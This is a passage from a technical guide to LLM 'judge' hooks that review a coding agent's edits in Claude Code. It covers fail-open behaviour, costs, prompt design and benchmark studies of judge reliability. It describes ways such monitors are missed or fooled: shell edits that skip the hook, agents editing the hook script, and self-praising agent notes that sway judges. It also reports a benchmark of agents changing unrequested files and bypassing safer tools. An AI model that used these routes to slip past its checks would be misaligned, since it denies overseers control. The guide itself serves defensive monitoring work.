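If the judge accepts the edit, the script prints nothing and ends with exit code 0 (an exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes). Claude Code then runs its normal permission checks. The script shouldn't print `"allow"`, because that skips the prompt in which the user approves the edit, and the judge has checked only the exception handling.

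Hooks on other events use a different format. To reject after an edit or when the agent tries to stop, a script prints `{"decision": "block", "reason": "..."}` without the `hookSpecificOutput` wrapper.

### When the check silently does nothing

A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the check breaks down, and fails closed if the breakdown blocks the action. Claude Code hooks fail open on most events by default. This is easy to miss because a session where the judge never ran looks much like one where it accepted everything.

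The hook probably fails most often because of an error in the script. A Python script that crashes exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code doesn't treat this code as a block. The user sees a short notice and the edit goes ahead. If the API key expires, for example, every edit the judge should have reviewed goes ahead without a verdict.

The remedy is `"onFailure": "block"`, which requires Claude Code 2.1.295 or later. It blocks the edit if the script crashes, can't start, times out or prints malformed JSON. The example script exits with code 1 when the judge's reply contains no clear verdict, so the setting covers that case too.

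A developer can test the `onFailure` setting by changing the model name in the script to one that doesn't exist, then asking Claude for an edit that includes an exception handler. Claude Code should refuse the edit with a message that includes `blocking because onFailure is "block"`. Deleting the script is a poor test because Python exits with code 2 when it can't find a script. Claude Code treats that code as a deliberate block, so it would refuse the edit even without the setting.

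Timeouts also fail open by default. Claude Code cancels the hook, discards its output and continues with the tool call. The default limit for a command hook is 600 seconds, so a stalled model call could delay an edit for ten minutes, and the edit would then go through unchecked. The example sets the limit to 30 seconds. The script times out each request after 10 seconds and retries once, so it should normally fail with a readable error before Claude Code cancels it.

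If a hook fails closed, an outage at the model's provider blocks every edit that needs a verdict. This matters little when the agent and the judge use the same provider, since the agent probably can't work during the outage either. When they use different providers, failing open may be better for a rule about code quality, as long as a person reviews the code later. Checks on actions that can leak a secret or delete data should still fail closed.

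Prompt hooks and agent hooks have no `onFailure` setting, so a judge that has to fail closed needs a command hook or an HTTP hook. An HTTP hook sends the event to a web server, such as a judge shared by a team. The reference has no separate rule for a prompt hook whose model call fails. Its general rule is that on most events the action goes ahead when a hook fails or times out, so it is safest to assume that a prompt hook fails open. A developer can check by giving the hook a `model` that doesn't exist and asking for an edit the hook should block.

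`onFailure` has no effect on hooks that run when the agent tries to stop. Blocking the stop would send the agent back to work, and Anthropic reasons that the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. A team that depends on a stop check should repeat it elsewhere, such as on the server that tests each proposed change.

The setting also doesn't help when stray text appears before the JSON. Some shells run the user's profile, a start-up script, before they run a hook. If the profile prints a greeting, Claude Code receives this:

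```text
Shell ready on arm64
{"decision": "block", "reason": "Not allowed"}
```

Because the output doesn't begin with a brace, Claude Code treats it as plain text and ignores the decision. This doesn't count as a failure, since the script ended with exit code 0 and plain text is valid output. The `args` field in the example stops a shell from causing this problem by making Claude Code start Python directly, but a library that prints to standard output inside the script could still cause it. The most reliable alternative is to reject with exit code 2 and write the reason to standard error, the separate channel for error messages, because stray text can't cancel that kind of block.

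A field at the wrong level has the same effect. If the script prints `permissionDecision` at the top level instead of inside `hookSpecificOutput`, the JSON is still valid, but Claude Code ignores the field without an error. This is an easy mistake because other events do expect their decision at the top level. Anthropic says to look in the debug log for `Hook output does not start with {` if there is stray text, and for `Hook JSON output had unrecognized keys` if a field is misplaced. Starting Claude Code with `claude --debug` turns the log on.

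Feeding a sample event to the script by hand shows whether it prints the right JSON, but not whether Claude Code acts on it. To check that, the developer has to ask Claude to write the original orders function and see whether the edit fails. This test is worth repeating after any change to the hook or the shell profile.

#### Changes the hook never sees

Even a hook that works correctly can miss file changes. The example covers only `Edit` and `Write`, but an agent can also change a file with a shell command such as `sed -i` or by running a short program. An agent that does this isn't necessarily trying to avoid the judge, since Claude Code sometimes directs Claude to edit files through the shell.

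Anthropic suggests a `Stop` hook that scans the project's files once per turn. A `PostToolUse` hook can also match `Bash|PowerShell` to check after each command, listing changed and new files with `git status --porcelain`. Matching `Bash` alone isn't enough on Windows, where Claude often uses PowerShell. Both scans miss changes the agent has already committed, because `git status` lists only uncommitted ones. A `UserPromptSubmit` hook can record the current commit at the start of the turn for the later scan to compare against.

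Two other Claude Code features help only in part. A `FileChanged` hook runs no matter what changed the file, but it watches only files the developer has named, and it can't block anything. Newer versions can also give `PostToolUse` hooks a list of the files a shell command changed, but Anthropic describes the list as best effort and advises against using it to enforce a policy.

Some gaps come from the configuration:

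- Matchers are case-sensitive, so `edit|write` never matches. The `/hooks` command shows which hooks Claude Code has loaded, but it doesn't prove that they match anything.
- Cloud sessions don't read the settings file in the developer's home folder, so a hook that has to run there belongs in the project's settings.
- In an interactive session, Claude Code runs no hooks from settings files until the user has marked the folder as trusted.
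- With `"async": true`, a command hook runs in the background and its decision has no effect.

The agent may also be able to edit the hook's files, and Claude Code normally picks up changed hook settings without a restart. A `ConfigChange` hook can block changes to the settings during a session, but it doesn't cover changes to the judge's script. A permission rule that denies edits to the script stops the edit tools and some shell commands from changing it. For stronger protection, the developer has to use a sandbox that limits which files commands can write to.

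### Delay and cost over 200 edits

The delay depends mainly on how many model calls the agent has to wait for. *Claude Code Guide*, a practitioner's handbook, estimates that a prompt hook takes 1 to 3 seconds and an agent hook takes 5 to 30 seconds or more. These rough estimates are enough to compare designs. A command hook that makes one call to a small model should take about as long as a prompt hook.

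For an upper limit on cost, Anthropic listed its flagship Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The table assumes that a small model costs an eighth of that, $1 and $5. It ignores the discount for input that the provider has cached. The other assumptions are:

- A prompt hook reads 2,000 tokens per verdict and writes 100.
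- The script sends 60 of the 200 edits to the judge, each with a whole file. It reads 6,000 tokens per verdict and writes 100.
- An agent hook reads 100,000 tokens per verdict, spread over about ten turns, and writes 2,000.
- The agent stops 15 times during the session.

| Design | Verdicts | Added delay | Cost with a small model | Cost with Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt hook on every edit | 200 | 3 to 10 minutes | $0.50 | $4.00 |
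| Script with a filter | 60 | 1 to 3 minutes | $0.39 | $3.12 |
| Agent hook on every edit | 200 | 17 to 100 minutes | $22 | $176 |
| Agent hook at every stop | 15 | 1 to 8 minutes | $1.65 | $13.20 |

The filter reduces the delay far more than the cost, because each remaining call includes a whole file. On these assumptions, running an agent hook on every edit is impractical, but running one at every stop is affordable. The hook's ability to read files and test results is also most useful at a stop.

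Adding judges doesn't necessarily add delay. Claude Code runs matching hooks in parallel, up to 12 prompt and agent hooks at once, so three judges with a rule each take about as long as the slowest one, though they cost three times as much. If a few seconds per edit is too long, a background command hook removes the wait. It can't block, but Claude Code can pass its findings to the agent on the next turn. That fits the alert-only arrangement Zhou and colleagues use for their model checks.

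### Other coding agents

Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot have their own hook systems, with different event names and formats. Most of the example script carries over, because the filter and the call to the judge don't depend on Claude Code. The developer has to rewrite the parts that read the event and print the decision. Settings such as `onFailure` may have no equivalent, so the developer needs to test whether a crashed script blocks the edit. The developer also needs to test whether the hook runs before the file changes, whether the agent receives the judge's reason, and whether edits made through the shell trigger the hook.

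## Writing the judge's instructions and choosing what it sees

A judge, like the coding agent, can ignore or misread the rule in its prompt. GitLab warns in its documentation that its AI code reviewer treats a team's custom instructions as guidance and isn't guaranteed to apply every one each time. Still, a judge has an easier task than the agent because its prompt contains little besides the rule and the code. Its developer can simplify the task further by wording the rule carefully and sending the right code.

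### One rule per call, or several

Many designers of judges separate the criteria. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark graded by five judges, uses independent criteria that each test one thing. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) goes further and uses a separate call for each criterion.

There is little evidence that judging each criterion in a separate call makes verdicts more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three small judges rate essays, chat replies and exam answers that humans had already rated, using the same criteria one at a time and all at once. The two methods were about equally accurate in 16 of 27 comparisons, and seven were inconclusive. Judging all the criteria at once was clearly more accurate in two comparisons and clearly less accurate in two. For two of the judges, separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much.

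One worry about combined calls is the halo effect, where a low mark on one criterion drags down the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 models that scored essays. Its strength varied widely among the models, but in the like-for-like comparison, no model showed a stronger effect than the more susceptible of two human raters.

None of this evidence is about code. For a hook, the better reason to give each rule its own judge is that the developer can count each judge's errors, and can reword or switch off one rule without affecting the verdicts on the others. Rules that need the same input can share a call if the reply contains a verdict for each.

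### Definition, examples and exceptions

A rule such as "Do not swallow exceptions" leaves the judge to decide what counts as swallowing, and it may decide wrongly. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python functions met their written requirements, then sorted 4,190 reasons the models gave for rejecting correct code. In 14% of these, the model had invented a requirement, and in 12% it had misread one. The most common kind, at 48%, was a broad claim that the logic was faulty, often without an example of an input that would fail.

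A definition leaves the judge less room for invention if it describes the harm. In the running example, the harm is that the caller can't tell a failure from a normal result.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) provides some evidence that explicit criteria help. It measured how well a judge agreed with experts about which of two answers was better, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Adding criteria raised kappa from 0.61 to 0.68 on summaries and from 0.49 to 0.79 on content generation. For content generation, the judge also had to grade each criterion before giving an overall verdict, so the criteria may not account for all of that gain.

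Examples should be borderline, because the judge will probably get the obvious cases right without help. *Auto-Reviewing Claude's Code* (Tune, 2025) gives a good pair, in which the two lines of code have the same form. Falling back to `'bank-transfer'` when a payment type is missing is bad, but falling back to `false` when a feature's on-off setting is missing could be fine.

There is little evidence that examples help. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), five annotated examples per criterion raised three small models' agreement with the correct labels by 5 to 12 percentage points. A fourth model didn't improve overall, because it gained 44 points on one criterion but lost 30 on another. These figures are rough because there were only 44 test cases, but they are a good reason to recheck all the verdicts after adding an example.

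The developer also has to write down the exceptions, because a judge can't infer that the shop accepts an empty "You may also like" panel. Some exceptions concern the rule's wording. For example, the judge prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* includes an instruction that an answer doesn't need to cover every example listed after "such as" in a criterion. Without that instruction, a judge could make the same mistake as Voria and colleagues' checking scripts.

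That prompt also has to explain that when a criterion describes something bad, "true" means the answer is bad. Most hook rules are prohibitions, so the same confusion can arise with any judge that answers yes or no. ACCEPT and REJECT are safer answers. In a Claude Code prompt hook, where the judge must set `ok` to true or false, the prompt should state that `true` means the edit may go ahead. This is practical advice, not based on a measured effect.

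### Quotation, "cannot tell" and a fixed format

Jin and Chen recommend that a judge cite the exact requirement the code violates and give an input that makes it fail. They based this advice on the errors they found, but didn't test it. The easiest evidence for a hook to require is a quotation of the offending line, because a program can check it. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a review system that looks for each quoted snippet in the change and then in the whole file. If both searches fail, a model tries to find the right place. A blocking hook should instead ignore a rejection if it can't find the quoted code. This prevents rejections based on invented code, but the judge can still misread real code.

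A judge that lacks information should be able to answer "cannot tell", but models use such an option too rarely. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study in which models answered by silently filling in missing facts 41.1% of the time. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that when models decline to answer, they are usually right to do so. When *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave judges of images and text an "N/A" option, two models used it in nearly half the cases in one group of tests. The scores that judges still gave were as unreliable as without the option. So "cannot tell" is a useful signal, but a firm verdict doesn't prove that the judge saw enough. Naming the situations that call for "cannot tell" probably helps, though these studies didn't test that.

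The hook then needs a response to "cannot tell":

- If the developer is present, the hook can return `"ask"` and let the developer decide.
- In an unattended run, it is better to accept the edit and log it for a later review if the rule is only about code quality.
- If many edits end this way, the hook can pass them to a slower judge that can open other files.
- If the action could leak a secret or delete data, the hook should block it.

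Alternatively, the judge can give a confidence score. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin for pull requests, scores each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80. Anthropic says this greatly reduces false positives but gives no figures. A developer who copies this approach needs labelled examples to find a threshold that works.

The output format matters because a program has to read the answer. The example script looks for ACCEPT or REJECT at the start of the reply. If the judge writes "I looked at the handler and see no problem. ACCEPT", the hook blocks the edit even though the judge accepted it. Searching for REJECT anywhere in the reply could cause the same error, because the judge might write "I see no reason to REJECT this".

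*GIM* avoids the problem by enforcing a schema, a fixed set of fields that the reply must contain, and by retrying failed calls up to three times. The verdict may still contradict the reason given for it. Jin and Chen had a model look for such contradictions and found 61 in GPT-4o's answers. In 93% of them, GPT-4o rejected the code while its explanation supported it. In most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's contradictions, it accepted the code while describing faults in it.

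### Changed lines, whole file or more

A judge can't apply even a perfect definition if it doesn't see what happens to the error. Suppose `fetch_orders` tries the network call three times:

```python
def fetch_orders(customer_id):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return api.get(f"/customers/{customer_id}/orders")
        except (ConnectionError, TimeoutError) as error:
            last_error = error
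    raise last_error
```

The agent has just added `TimeoutError` to the handler. A judge that sees only the changed lines gets this:

```python
        except (ConnectionError, TimeoutError) as error:
            last_error = error
```

These lines show a handler that stores the error and carries on, so the judge will probably reject the edit. But the function raises the error after the third failure, so the handler is correct. Sending the judge the whole function or file prevents this false rejection.

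For a shared helper such as `load_items`, the judge also needs the calling code. A script can search the project for the helper's name and include a few lines around each call. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a review assistant that selects related code this way. Its makers decided against sending the whole codebase because of the cost and the limit on a model's input length.

The extra code has to be relevant. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that when an automatic search had supplied unrelated code, the models reliably caught only problems visible in the change itself, such as spelling and style errors. The paper favours reviewers that look up the code they need. *OpenCodeReview* gives its reviewers tools for this, such as one that finds a function's callers, and tells them to comment only on the file under review.

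Even relevant code may help a judge only a little. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) added neighbouring code and similar past changes to each review. Its main score rose by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every issue it found, and by 1.16 when the model named only the most important one.

Other rules need other inputs:

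| Input | What it helps the judge decide | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed lines | Whether a comment is needless | The surrounding code may justify the change |
| Whole file after the edit | Whether the code raises an error later | The judge may reject the edit for an old violation |
| Calling code | Whether the caller can do without the data | The search may return unrelated code |
| User's request | Whether the edit goes beyond the task | A later message may have changed the task |
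| Test output | Whether the tests pass, or which one fails | The code may have changed since the last run |
| Session record | Whether the agent ran the checks it reports | The agent's own account may sway the judge |

Because of that last risk, Anthropic tested hiding the agent's own text from the classifier that judges its actions. To help a judge check a claim such as "all tests pass", a script can extract the commands and their results from the record and leave out the agent's commentary.

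### TDD Guard: judging edits by the test results

Test output is the key input for TDD Guard (Nizar, 2025), an open-source hook for Claude Code. It enforces test-driven development, in which a programmer first writes a failing test, then writes just enough code to pass it, and finally refactors the code, which means tidying it without changing what it does.

TDD Guard collects the latest test results through a reporter, an add-on for the project's test software. When the agent tries to change a file, a model judges whether the change follows test-driven development. If it doesn't, TDD Guard blocks the change and explains what the agent should do instead.

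The judge can't reach the right verdict from the code alone, because the verdict also depends on whether a test is failing and what that test requires. Suppose the agent has written a test that requires network errors to reach the caller of `fetch_orders`, and the test fails. Removing the faulty handler is then the right edit. If the agent also adds a cache for orders, TDD Guard should block the edit because it goes beyond the test. Without the failing test, even removing the handler would be premature.

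A fixed rule could check whether any test is failing. The model decides whether an edit does more than the failing test requires. This is hardest during refactoring, when all the tests pass and so none calls for the edit. Moving a network call into a helper function is fine, but adding a retry is new behaviour. When one edit does both, the verdict depends on how closely the judge reads it, so the test cases for any judge of this kind should include such edits.

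Nizar also found that the agent often skipped refactoring or made only superficial changes, leaving code that worked but contained duplication and parts that depended too closely on each other. Nizar concluded that blocking violations mechanically doesn't by itself lead to better software. The agent was following the order of steps, so a stricter rule about that order would hardly have helped.

Nizar then added prompts for basic refactoring, which the project's linter triggered, but left deeper changes to the developers. A good measure of design was hard to find. Most of the tools Nizar tried for detecting needless complexity either tracked the number of lines or needed too much setup.

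TDD Guard users can replace the judge's rules by editing a text file. *Custom TDD Instructions* advises them to start from the default rules, change them gradually and keep them "clear and actionable". It also recommends denying the agent access to the file. In April 2026 the project's roadmap still listed checks on edits made through shell commands, which the example hook also lacks.

### Nick Tune's review at the end of a turn

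Tune's automatic review waits until the agent has finished its edits, so it doesn't reject half-finished work. One hook logs every file the agent changes. When the agent tries to stop, a second hook blocks it and makes the agent start a separate reviewer. The reviewer gets only the list of changed files, so it reads the code without the agent's account of it.

The reviewer checks code against quality rules that linters handle badly. These rules cover vague names such as "helper", business decisions in the wrong part of the program, and default values that hide missing data. In the run that Tune shows, the review took 52 seconds, used 18,000 tokens, and found three violations, including a file path stored as plain text where the rules called for a dedicated type. Other reviews take a few minutes. *automatic code review*, a plugin with the same name and design, uses Haiku as the reviewer and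 lets it read and search files but not change them.

The design has two weak points. The agent may commit its changes before the review starts, and the review happens only if the agent obeys the instruction to start it. Tune's post describes how the review works but doesn't measure how often the reviewer is wrong.

### Choosing the judge's model

A small model is a natural first choice for a hook that runs on every edit, but it may not be good enough. TDD Guard's *Validation Model Configuration* describes Claude Haiku 3.5 as "Fastest but unreliable results" and Opus 4.1 as "Best results but slowest". The default was Sonnet 4, between the two. All three models are old, and the page gives no measurements. A developer can start with a current small model and switch to a larger one only if the small one makes too many errors on saved edits.

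A judge from another company may be less likely to favor the agent's style of code, but it may still share the agent's blind spots. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek tended to make the same mistakes, and that larger models from those companies made them too. They suggest that human raters may follow conventions that the criteria leave out. If so, clearer criteria could help more than a second provider, which would also add another API key and another possible outage.

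Asking a judge for written reasoning can make it reject more correct code. Jin and Chen asked models for a yes or no, then for a verdict with an explanation, then for a corrected version as well. On one set of short functions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections rose from 26% to 34% and then 36%, while its misses fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. GPT-4o's false rejections rose from 26% to 73%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, became slightly less strict on the same functions when asked for an explanation but no correction.

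The models in this study gave their verdict before the explanation, so the request for an explanation seems to have been enough to make them stricter. The study doesn't show what happens when a model reasons first, as the prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* requires. The agent still needs a reason after a rejection, but one sentence is enough, and the judge shouldn't write a fix. The developer could also ask for only the verdict, then request the reason in a second call after a rejection.

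Long internal reasoning may also make a judge answer "cannot tell" less often. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports a finding that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. That result is from 2025, so it may not hold for current models.

A newer option is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. A hook could use a decision model to approve obviously acceptable edits and send the rest to a model that can write an explanation. The tests didn't include code, so this setup would need a trial first.

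### A weak prompt and a better one

The example script has a weak prompt:

```text
Rule: Do not swallow exceptions; let network errors reach the caller.
Does the new text break the rule? Reply ACCEPT, or REJECT: and one sentence why.
```

This one should work better:

```text
Check one rule and ignore every other problem in the code.
Rule: Do not swallow exceptions; let network errors reach the caller.

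You receive the old text, the new text, the whole file after the edit,
and any code we found that calls the changed function.

REJECT if the edit lets code catch an error and carry on, so that the
caller cannot tell the failure from a normal result. Logging the error
is not enough.

ACCEPT if any of these explains the handler:
- The code raises the error again, there or later, under any name.
- The data is only for the "You may also like" panel.
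- An optional settings file is missing and the program uses defaults.
- The same violation was there before the edit.

CANNOT_TELL if the verdict depends on code you cannot see.

Examples:
- Orders: logs ConnectionError, returns an empty list. REJECT
- Orders: stores the error, raises it after the last retry. ACCEPT
- Shared helper: returns an empty list, no callers shown. CANNOT_TELL

A comment that calls a fallback safe is not evidence.

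Fill in these fields:
quote: the offending line, copied exactly, or empty
reason: one sentence for a rejection, otherwise empty
verdict: ACCEPT, REJECT or CANNOT_TELL
```

The opening line discourages the judge from rejecting an edit over style or speed. The definition covers a handler that logs an error but still returns an empty list, which Ruff's rule accepts. The first three exceptions record decisions that only the developer can make. The fourth exception is needed because the judge now sees the whole file, and that exception works only if the script also sends the old text.

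The examples are all borderline, and each has a different verdict. The line about comments guards against an agent that labels its own fallback as safe. The quotation comes before the verdict so that the judge has to look for evidence first, a precaution with no measured benefit. The output format has no field for a fix.

Once the script has read the fields into `answer`, it can check the quotation:

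```python
def squash(text):
    return " ".join(text.split())

quote = squash(answer["quote"])
if answer["verdict"] == "REJECT" and (not quote or quote not in squash(after)):
    answer["verdict"] = "CANNOT_TELL"
```

The `squash` function normalizes spacing. The script searches the whole file because an edit can break the rule by deleting a line, such as the final `raise last_error`, in which case the offending handler is outside the new text.

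Comparing the two prompts on a few edits won't show which is better. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent identical requests twice, 7% to 14% of the verdicts changed, so a small improvement could easily be due to chance.

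## How reliably models judge code

A judge can make the same mistake every time, as well as random ones. Researchers measure how often judges are wrong by giving them code that has already been tested and comparing their verdicts with the test results. The scores show which kinds of model judge well and what causes errors, but they are not a hook's error rates, because most benchmarks have the judge decide whether a program works or which of two programs is better.

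### Choosing between two programs

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models as judges on 5,352 pairs of code solutions. Strong models wrote several solutions to each of 1,055 programming-contest problems. Each pair contains two solutions to the same problem, one that passed all the problem's tests and one that failed at least one. The judge has to pick the one that passed without running either.

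The benchmark has two further tasks. In code repair, the judge sees a faulty program with its error message and chooses between two attempted fixes. In unit-test generation, it chooses between two tests, one of which expects the wrong output. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, so guessing would score 50%. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct choices:

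| Judge | Type | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Large, reasoning | 82 | 85 | 79 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Large, reasoning | 79 | 83 | 77 | 80 |
| Qwen3-14B | Small, reasoning | 72 | 74 | 68 | 71 |
| Qwen3-8B | Small, reasoning | 71 | 72 | 54 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Large, no reasoning | 58 | 66 | 53 | 59 |
| Self-Taught-70B | Trained as a judge, no reasoning | 57 | 60 | 52 | 56 |
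| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Small, no reasoning | 53 | 55 | 51 | 53 |

The clearest pattern is that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, judged code better than other models. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge. The reasoning models were also newer, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Size made less difference. Qwen3 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters, 71% with 14 billion and 72% with 32 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the larger Claude Opus 4 (76%).

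The example hook asks a small model for a short verdict without reasoning, so it is closer to the weaker group. If the model has a reasoning mode, a developer can turn it on and test it on saved edits to see whether the verdicts improve enough to justify the longer wait.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 99% of the easiest code-generation pairs correctly but only 62% of the hardest. Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many strong judges got a pair right, so low scores on the hard pairs partly follow from that definition.

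### Judging one program on its own

A model judging code in a hook has no second program to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues tested this situation by having ten of the models score each solution separately from 1 to 5. In about half the pairs, both solutions got the same score. Qwen3-14B scored the good solution higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 8%, and the same in 47%.

Ties are a serious problem for a hook that accepts every solution scoring above a threshold, such as 4 or higher. When a good and a bad solution get the same score, the hook treats them alike, so it is wrong about one of them. Qwen3-14B's results imply that a hook using it would get at least 27% of its verdicts wrong, whatever threshold the developer chose. Comparing two solutions probably helps because it draws the judge's attention to the lines that differ. Sending the old text along with the new text might help in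 a similar way, though this study didn't test that.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions against written descriptions and answer only "correct" or "wrong". People had written some of the code, and the same eight models had written the rest. The researchers again used tests to determine the right answers. They first removed problems with unreliable tests, including 26 Java problems where an empty function or one that returned a dummy value would pass.

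The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, rejected 28% of the correct Java methods and accepted 50% of the faulty ones. In Python, it rejected 54% of the correct functions and accepted 35% of the faulty ones. The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 82% of the correct Java methods and 79% of the faulty ones, so its verdict was almost no help in telling them apart. Some models often gave no usable verdict, including DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, which gave none for 22% of the Python functions.

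The results were much the same for functions that needed no outside libraries, so missing context doesn't seem to explain them. But all eight models are now more than two years old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

Small models have scored better on the easier task of choosing between two programs. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on pairs from *CodeJudgeBench*. When asked directly, the models chose correctly in 73% of all comparisons, 94% of easy ones and 45% of hard ones.

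*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested some judges with only about 4 billion parameters. On the code-generation pairs, Qwen3-4B averaged 71% accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a slightly smaller model specially trained on code, averaged 53%, little better than chance. The 71% may overstate Qwen3-4B's reliability, because the model gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs. It often kept writing until it reached the output limit. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave a usable verdict 99% of the time.

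These studies are recent, but the small models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. Current small models may do considerably better, so the old scores are a poor reason to rule them out. The more lasting lesson is that models of similar size can differ greatly as judges, and that neither training on code nor well-formatted output guarantees good verdicts.

### Judging a whole run

A judge that runs when the agent stops has to read a long record of actions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that overstep during ordinary tasks, for example by changing files nobody asked them to touch. Its benchmark covers 11 kinds of misbehavior. Programs detect seven, and a judge reads the agent's log to detect the other four.

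To check the judge, three annotators labelled 200 agent runs, and the majority decided each label. The table shows the share of runs on which each model agreed with that label, with kappa in brackets. A kappa of 0 again means chance agreement.

| What the judge looks for | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent skipped required files or read unneeded ones | 96.5% (0.85) | 85% (0.08) | 85% (−0.01) |
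| The agent failed to do what the user asked | 72% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| The agent changed its environment unnecessarily | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98% (−0.01) | 74% (−0.01) |
| The agent wasted computing resources | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98% (−0.01) | 48% (0.01) |

Instruction following was the hardest criterion for Gemini and Claude to assess. Do and colleagues explain that the judge has to track every action, then work out whether the combined result meets all the requirements. Checking which files the agent read is much simpler, because the judge only needs to look for each listed file name in the log.

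The stop hook uses Haiku to decide whether all tasks are complete, which is the harder kind of question. Haiku's answers would probably be more reliable if each prompt covered one requirement and included only the relevant part of the log.

The high percentages in the last two rows are misleading. At 98% agreement, Claude and the annotators disagreed on only four of 200 runs. If the kappa comes from the same labels, a value just below zero means that they never flagged the same run, so Claude would have missed every violation and raised only false alarms. A judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with the annotators slightly more often.

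Do and colleagues point out that kappa can be very low when violations are rare, even if raw agreement is high. But violations are rare in a hook too, and a developer needs the judge to find them. Gemini's results for the last two criteria also combine high raw agreement with very low kappa. This casts doubt on some of the benchmark's own findings that rely on Gemini's verdicts, such as the finding that an agent changed its environment unnecessarily in 53% of runs on one group of tasks.

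Do and colleagues also tried to reduce the misbehavior. Adding written rules to the prompt hardly helped, and the average misbehavior rate rose slightly for one of the two agents. Their CODE-KIT system instead selects rules and specialized tools for each task, such as a tool that can change only the body of one function. It cut the average rate from 12.8% to 6.1% for one agent and from 18.2% to 12.3% for the other. The second agent could still use its general file editor and the shell, so it sometimes bypassed the safer tools. A tool that makes a violation impossible is a better choice than a judge that has to spot the violation afterwards.

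### Descriptions that sway the judge

Some errors come from how the code reaches the judge. Zhao and colleagues took the *CodeJudgeBench* pairs and added a short note describing the two programs, without changing any code. They tested notes on eleven themes, one at a time. The favorable or distinctive description always belonged to the first program, which was the correct one in half the trials. Here are the scores of the two Qwen models on code generation, again as percentages of correct choices:

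| Description of the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, second correct | Qwen3-4B, first correct | Qwen3-4B, second correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61 | 44 | 68 | 75 |
| Has a confident tone | 93 | 8 | 76 | 67 |
| Is a refined revision | 87 | 17 | 77 | 65 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78 | 24 | 72 | 72 |
| Is long and highly detailed | 30 | 72 | 58 | 80 |
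| Comes from the judge's own model family | 64 | 46 | 67 | 74 |

With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first program about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. The note about length made both models favor the second program instead. The notes affected Qwen3-4B much less, but still moved its scores by up to 10 points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, but only with the correct program first. On code generation, its score rose from 80% to 89% when a note called the first program refined. On unit tests, it fell from 77% to 61% when a note mentioned rich formatting and engaging trivia. The rise could reflect better judging or a bias toward the program the note praised, which was always the correct one. The drop is clearer evidence of a problem, because the note had nothing to do with which test was correct.

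The probabilities that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B assigns to the next word, which names the winner, suggest how this happens. On one hard pair, where the first program was correct, the model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.012. The note about a confident tone raised this to 0.707 and reversed the verdict. On an easy pair, where the second program was correct, the same note lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.977 to 0.594 but didn't change the verdict. These are only two examples, but they fit the broader finding that irrelevant cues matter most when the judge is unsure based on the code alone.

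In a hook, this kind of description is most likely to come from the agent. A final message such as "I refined the error handling and carefully checked every edge case" combines several of these cues. This is another reason to leave the agent's commentary out of the judge's input.

### The order of the programs

The first row of the table involves no descriptions, so it also shows an effect of order. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did better when the correct program came first, and Qwen3-4B did better when it came second. Jiang and colleagues found differences of up to 14 percentage points from swapping the programs. The better order can also vary by task within one model. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct program first in code generation and second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by order.

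A hook that judges one edit isn't comparing two programs, so it can't favor whichever comes first. Its prompt may still present the old text, the new text and several examples in a particular order, and none of these studies tested whether that order matters. A developer who rearranges the prompt should therefore check it again.

### Comments, names and harmless rewrites

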